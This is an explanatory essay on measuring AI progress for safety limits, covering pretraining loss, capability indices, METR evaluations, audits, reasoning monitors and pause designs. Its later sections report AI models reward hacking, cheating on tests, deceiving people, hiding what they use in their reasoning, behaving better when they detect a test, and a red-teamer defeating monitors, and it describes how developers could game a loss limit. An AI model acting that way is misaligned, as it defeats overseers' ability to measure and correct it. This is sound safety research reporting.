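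Developers can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know which abilities it will have. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of the questions, while one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds on 60%, so steady improvement on tokens can appear as a jump in the test score. This explains some jumps after the fact, but developers still can't predict which tasks the next drop in loss will make possible.

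A lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy to score better on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For example, suppose two models answer four questions with one-token answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90% on three questions and 1% on the fourth. The second gives the right answer 40% on all four, but on two of them it gives a wrong answer 45%. The first model gets three right and the second only two, yet the second has the lower loss, 0.92 compared with 1.23.

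Some forecasters add an intermediate measurement between the inputs and the test result. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then use it to predict the score. Both approaches can forecast results only on tests that already exist.

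### OpenAI's losses and the proposal for common limits

Laboratories had mostly kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

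The table gives the approximate losses reported in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
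| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | at least 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

These differences look small because they are averages per token. A drop of 0.02 makes the correct token only 2% more probable, but the gains multiply across tokens, so a correct passage of 1,000 tokens becomes about 500 million times more probable.

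Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks because models soon reach the top of those, while loss has remained a consistent measure for years. The post proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and adds that possibly nobody is testing for them today.

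Pachocki also names four weaknesses of loss as a metric. Laboratories calculate it on different data, it doesn't measure performance on particular tasks, it leaves out gains from later training, and nobody knows its floor, the lowest value it can reach. Because the floor is unknown, equal drops in loss may not be equal progress. Going from 0.76 to 0.74 would remove 8% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but 18% if it were 0.65.

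### A sevenfold acceleration

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

If developers defined a step as a drop of 0.02, each step would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would need about three years to reach the window that concerns Pachocki at the old rate, but only five or six months at the new one.

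Both rates are rough estimates, because thirteen models are few for fitting two lines and the date where they meet, and only nine months of data follow the break. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The older rate also averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released the two models within about a year of each other. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

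The chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two.

There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession. The pace should slow once the backlog is gone, though it may not if AI systems are speeding up the research itself. Anyone who sets limits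 by the calendar would need to know which explanation is right, but nine months of losses from one company can't settle it.

### Tokenizers, small samples and gaming

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and loss per token depends on how finely it cuts. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The second model seems almost a year ahead at the new rate, although the two are equally good. Davidmanheim raises this because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit.

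OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and for this problem they are right. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.225 for both models. But the published figures may not be corrected for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and part of the plateau after GPT-4 would be an artefact.

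Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the whole curve may come from the measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test set of code is small. If the loss on individual tokens typically varies by about 1.5, an average over 10,000 independent tokens is uncertain by 0.015, nearly a full step of 0.02. With a million tokens, the uncertainty falls to 0.0015. Comparing models on the same text cancels some of this noise, but a small sample may also cover only a few kinds of program.

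Ord's other concern is that newer models train on more code, so they might improve on a code test without improving much elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing published after their training data ended. The three losses rose and fell together, and the results were similar whichever one was used. This makes Ord's concern less likely to be serious, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's own models.

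Deliberate gaming is harder to deal with. A company under a limit would want its model's loss to look higher than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would catch that at once, but a developer could more subtly shift 2% of the probability in every prediction to nonsense tokens. That would raise the loss by 0.02, a whole step, without changing how the model ranked the sensible tokens.

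Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They admit that the line would sometimes be unclear, such as if a company began training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to game than most of the alternatives. It does seem harder to game than a benchmark, where a model can simply give wrong answers. But an AI developer can change the model to suit the test, whereas someone faking a lower plasma current would need access to the meter.

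### Kaplan's reply and capability indices

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and giving reasons not to rely on loss alone. The main evidence is a comparison between loss and an index of general capability.

Such an index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI built the best-known public version using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

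1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds the values that best match all the known results. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores link the two, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. According to a set of notes called *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

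极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese technology column, lists the scores that Kaplan used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same as 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same as 3.5 | 140 |

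From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught the later models to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss was more than a full step lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

Kaplan's objections follow from this. Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, and a company can change the number by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also encourage laboratories to focus more on reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make progress. 极客慢生活 connects this to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then deceived people and evaded monitoring. Lorica (2026), in *The Case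 Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that laboratories would spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, which would let them advance quickly once it was lifted.

Ivanov's data can be used to estimate roughly how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. They cover reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies.

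It may not carry over, because companies under a cap would put more people and compute into later training. OpenAI gained 22 points at constant loss in only eleven months, but reasoning models first appeared during that period, and it may not be able to repeat the gain. But later training might stall without better pretrained models to work on. Larsen and colleagues say this is unclear but think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour a cap, since a partial slowdown could be extended later.

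As an alternative, Kaplan proposes combining measures of finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports some related figures on the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute.

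A capability index captures progress from every stage of training, but it measures small steps imprecisely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov quotes a pace of 16.6 points a year for the best models on that index, so the range covers about five months of progress. The index could not reliably distinguish two models seven weeks apart. Evaluators also have to keep adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, and they can't score a model until it exists.

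### The nearest equivalent of plasma current

Builders choose plasma current and code distance in advance, and tested formulas connect both to performance. AI developers also choose compute in advance, but its connection to performance changes several-fold each year, as if a million amperes in this year's tokamak achieved what took six million in last year's. A capability index is closer to fusion gain, which matters in its own right but which builders learn only after running the machine.

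Loss comes closest to being a setting, at least for pretraining. It is strictly a result, like confinement time, but developers can forecast it from small runs and choose the size of a large run to reach a particular value. Companies could also compare their models' losses if they measured them per character on the same, sufficiently large test set. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create such a test set fairly easily.

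Loss would then define the step in pretraining, and later training would need its own measure. The best available one is the gain in the capability index between the pretrained model and the finished one, which would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Using two measures is clumsier than using one, but tokamak planners also have to choose current, field and heating power separately, and a machine can take a large step in one and a small step in another.

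### Steps of a few weeks

AI's steps come faster than those in fusion or quantum computing. JET first ran in 1983, and ITER should produce its first plasma in 2034. Quantum companies release a new processor about once a year. Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI released the model's successor about ten weeks later, in mid-November (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In 1997, JET's physicists needed longer than that just to flush the tritium out of the machine's walls, and they learned what had gone wrong partly through this slow work.

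Unlike a tokamak, an AI model can help to design its successor, by writing code and running experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and leads to still more capable models. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step of 0.02 took seven weeks and each later step took a tenth less time than the one before. Ten steps would take 46 weeks instead of 70, and the tenth would take less than three, so an investigation that could be finished during the first step could take longer than the whole of the tenth.

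Nobody yet knows how strong the loop is. Davidson thinks recent evidence shows that better models supply much more research labour than expected, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold progress back. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) doubts that the loop explains the recent acceleration. Scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were much use in research, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have sped up just once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, each company's index should keep rising at its new, steady rate, whereas a strong loop would make it curve upwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year, or about four points per seven-week step, so it will take several more models to tell a line from a curve.

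## Instruments for AI models: training curves, evaluations and audits

A capability index can show that models are improving faster than before, but not why. Developers need other instruments to find the cause, and they have one advantage over the builders of tokamaks. ITER's engineers have to find a line of sight and a cable route for every sensor, whereas a developer can copy any number inside a neural network at any moment without disturbing it. Knowing which of the billions of numbers matter is harder. So far, developers can explain faults in the training process fairly well, but they are much less able to explain faults in what a model has learned.

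### Loss spikes

The most basic instrument is the loss curve, which should fall smoothly during training. When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, the loss jumped about 20 times, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that they had not seen these spikes in their smaller models. After each spike, they went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of text, and the spike did not return. The same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint, so the text alone was not to blame, and the team did not have an explanation.

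Researchers have used statistics from inside the network to explain some other breakdowns. In a model's attention layers, each pair of tokens has a score, called an attention logit, and the exponentials of these scores determine how much one token draws on another. When two tokens compete, a score difference of 2 gives the higher one 88% of the weight, and a difference of 20 gives it all but about two billionths. The layer then ignores almost everything else, and training can hardly correct it, because small changes in the scores barely affect the output. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, found scores growing uncontrollably in image models with around 8 billion parameters, whose training broke down after a few thousand steps. They fixed this by normalising the quantities used to compute the scores.

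Few researchers can afford to make a model of that size fail repeatedly in order to study it. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the fault in small models by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They trained models of many sizes, starting from about 10 million parameters, at a wide range of learning rates. At high rates, the attention logits in the small models grew uncontrollably, as they had in large models at ordinary rates, and the fix that worked for the large models also worked for the small ones. Larger models failed at lower learning rates.

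The researchers then used the logits to forecast whether a larger model would diverge. Earlier runs had diverged (the loss rose and did not recover) when the largest logit passed about 10,000. The researchers plotted the largest logit against model size at a learning rate of 0.01 and extended the curve to 4.8 billion parameters, a size they had not yet trained. At that size, the curve was above the threshold. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the forecast value. A forecast of the loss could not have predicted the divergence, because such forecasts are based on the assumption that training will go smoothly.

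The same experiments turned up a fault that causes no spike at all. Adam, the most common program for updating parameters, works from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a parameter changed slightly. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so that all parameters move at a similar pace, and adds a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

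update ∝ average gradient / (typical gradient + ε)

The usual ε is 10⁻⁸. If the typical gradient is 10⁻⁶, ε shrinks the update by 1%. At 10⁻⁸ it halves the update, and at 10⁻⁹ it cuts the update to an eleventh of its intended size. Wortsman and colleagues saw gradients shrink towards this range as models grew, and they improved the loss of their 4.8-billion-parameter model by reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵. Without the gradient statistics, they would have seen only smooth training and a slightly worse loss than the model should have reached.

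A year later, some of the same researchers trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, for *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They confirmed that a badly scaled ε wipes out small gradients in large models, and proposed a version of Adam without ε. Developers also now routinely monitor attention logits. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a medium-sized trial in which the logits quickly passed 1,000. The company added a rule that scales them back whenever they exceed 100, then trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

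This is close to good practice in fusion because it identifies a physical cause, models it with little compute and tests the resulting forecast. But Wortsman and colleagues began with faults that others had already seen in large runs, and a small model can't be tuned to reproduce a fault nobody has seen. Training statistics also provide little information about what a model is learning. Gradients can look normal while reinforcement learning teaches the model to cheat.

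### Testing checkpoints

If a finished model has an unexpected skill, developers can test the checkpoints they saved during training to find when it appeared. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a family of 16 language models, for this kind of research, and published 154 checkpoints of each. If a skill persists once it appears, a researcher needs only eight tests to find when it appeared, because each test can halve the range of checkpoints left to search. The order of the training text is also public, so the researcher can then look up what the model had just processed.

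Pretraining checkpoints are awkward to test because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. Evaluators have to put worked examples in the prompt or do some quick post-training first, so a poor score may reflect this preparation more than the model.

Tests during post-training can be more useful for finding faults in a model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes early versions that complied with harmful requests, including requests for help planning attacks, when the operator's instructions told them to. Anthropic then found it had accidentally left out training examples prepared for this problem. The test detected only the fault, not its cause, but it came early enough for Anthropic to trace the cause and retrain.

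### METR's time horizons

For finished models, METR measures ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the chance of success is

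1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off with length. A model whose horizon is two hours has an even chance on a two-hour task. If *k* were 0.8, it would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than about 21 minutes. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

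The runs should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and people have to check for cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents hacked the test or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Without a check for cheating, those runs would have counted as evidence of the agents' ability.

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than fourteen months of progress. When a model passes nearly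 every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Time horizons are therefore better for judging the pace of progress than for deciding whether one model has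 passed a fixed limit.

### The November 2026 update

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) combines them with other tests of skills that matter for AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these skills "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended and call for judgement.

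On tasks that a program can check, the exponential trend continued. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, faster than the little under two doublings a year that Cotra reports for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a suite that is adequate up to 16 hours needs 128-hour tasks a year later. Measurement therefore becomes more expensive and less exact as models get stronger. Timing three professionals on one 128-hour task would take 384 hours of paid work, which is probably why the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates.

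The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to grade philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, and to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two reports are hard to reconcile, but the second suggests that judgement is improving too. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

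An evaluation can measure a skill well and still poorly predict how a model will perform in real work. In November OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the predicted horizons from a capability index. METR had warned that its tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, and that its human testers are more like new contractors than experienced staff who know the project.

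### Audits and interpretability

An alignment audit is a search for harmful aims or habits that ordinary tests may have missed. Auditors hold long conversations with the model in invented situations and examine its training data and internal workings. Researchers can test whether this works only if they already know which harmful aims or habits the model has.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. This suggests that audits can work when auditors have full access, and that they are harder without it. But the study tested only one model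 with one planted fault, and the teams knew there was something to find.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is the closest equivalent to Google's engineers measuring qubit frequencies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation found by tracing.

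The researchers say the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a sum takes one short step, whereas an agent in 2026 may write thousands of lines before it does anything wrong. Interpretability can already identify the cause of a model's behavior in some cases, but nobody has shown that it can explain as large a share of cases with larger models and longer tasks.

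### Reading a model's reasoning

Most of the strongest models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives developers a plain-language record, but the record is useful only if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

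A model can use a hint without a long chain of thought, so it has little need to write down that it did. But METR's *Progress Report*, which draws on access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, concludes that these models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Their architecture did not allow long step-by-step reasoning without it, so METR judged that reading the reasoning was likely to work as monitoring. The companies also said they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model rewarded for reassuring text would produce it whether or not it was true.

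The evidence is mixed on whether models become harder to monitor as they scale. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models from OpenAI and other companies. They found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that more reinforcement learning had not made monitoring materially harder. But when they compared a small model that reasoned at length with a similarly capable large model that reasoned briefly, the small one was easier to monitor. A larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring written reasoning may gradually become less effective as models grow, and a later change of architecture could make it impossible.

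METR also tested the monitoring software. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and defeated the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models do most of their planning in writing, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

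### Evaluation awareness

A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it otherwise would. Fusion and quantum computing don't have this problem. Measuring a plasma doesn't change how it behaves, and although reading a qubit changes its state, physicists can calculate how.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen test was rated higher than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents doing tasks than on chats.

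Models' ability to tell tests from real use appears to grow with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signals that separate the two in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The signals became stronger with size, roughly along a power law. They may partly reflect prompt format, since test questions often look alike. A model can also have such a signal without acting on it.

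Other studies show that models do act on their awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness, misbehaviour increased in some tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, so part of that fall may not carry over to real use.

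This can mislead a developer who compares one model with the next. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1.4%. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate is 0.7%. The developer would think that misbehaviour had halved, when only the model's ability to spot a test had changed. ITER's engineers could measure their sensors' false readings with test coils in a fission reactor. To measure the equivalent error, AI evaluators would need to know how the model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

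Records from actual use help because they contain no test for the model to recognise. Looking inside the network, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, also helps. Neither gives a simple correction factor, and a good result on a conduct test is now weaker evidence than the same result from a model that could not tell tests from real work.

### Anthropic's three measures

Instruments can also be pointed at the company that builds the models. If AI systems are speeding up research, the next step may come sooner than planned, and no test of a finished model will show that in time. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published three measures of its own development process:

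- how much of its AI research AI systems carry out;
- how well it can oversee, and intervene in, what AI agents do on its systems;
- how it divides its computing power.

The first metric is meant to detect a shift from AI that "collaborates" with researchers to AI that leads, for instance by choosing the research direction (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic chose the third metric partly because compute is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. It published its methods so that other companies could report the same figures, and it plans to have outside evaluators, working inside the company, check them.

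Compute allocation is the closest of the three to a physical measurement. The share of research done by AI depends on what counts as research and who counts it. But all three could help to explain a change of pace, which a capability index alone cannot do.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure that pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

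The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth in the period before.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This estimate depends on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at the same rate.

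METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers must be working if AI is the cause. Progress depends on both algorithms and training compute, so doubling its pace through software alone would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

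In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, as distinct from final training runs. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both rise fourfold, progress rises fourfold, but the labour alone would have raised it only 2.1-fold. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. A limit on research compute would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right.

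Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the kinds of evidence removed, which include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason if the aim is to slow the race down. But the public is left with a result and without the data that would explain it.

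An earlier document shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

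METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which Anthropic considers among the easiest measures to verify. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so no outsider has verified the split yet.

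## Setting pause points in AI development

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding did not by itself oblige anyone to slow down. Designing a binding pause point requires choosing what triggers the pause, what stops, what the developer must show before restarting, and who decides.

A developer could pause pretraining, later training, its own staff's use of a finished model, or release to customers. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to help build its successor. If the developer stops a training run, its staff can still do research with the models they already have.

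### Six designs

| Design | Trigger | What stops | Restart condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Training and deployment of that model and similar ones, at every participating company | Precautions in place and safety thresholds met | The companies, a shared auditor or a regulator |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Models outgrow the company's safeguards | Further scaling, or deployment | Safeguards that match the model's abilities | Anthropic |
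| Common limits (November 2026) | Pretraining loss and other measurements reach a set value | Development beyond the limit | A concrete advance in monitoring | Not specified |
| Compute cap (November 2026) | None, because the cap always applies | Capabilities research above a set share of compute | None | An auditor checks the figures |
| Delay before internal use (November 2026) | A company produces a substantially stronger model | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Legislators set the delay and an auditor supervises it |
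| Waiting period (November 2026) | A company produces a much stronger model | Use of that model to improve later ones | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency could lengthen it |

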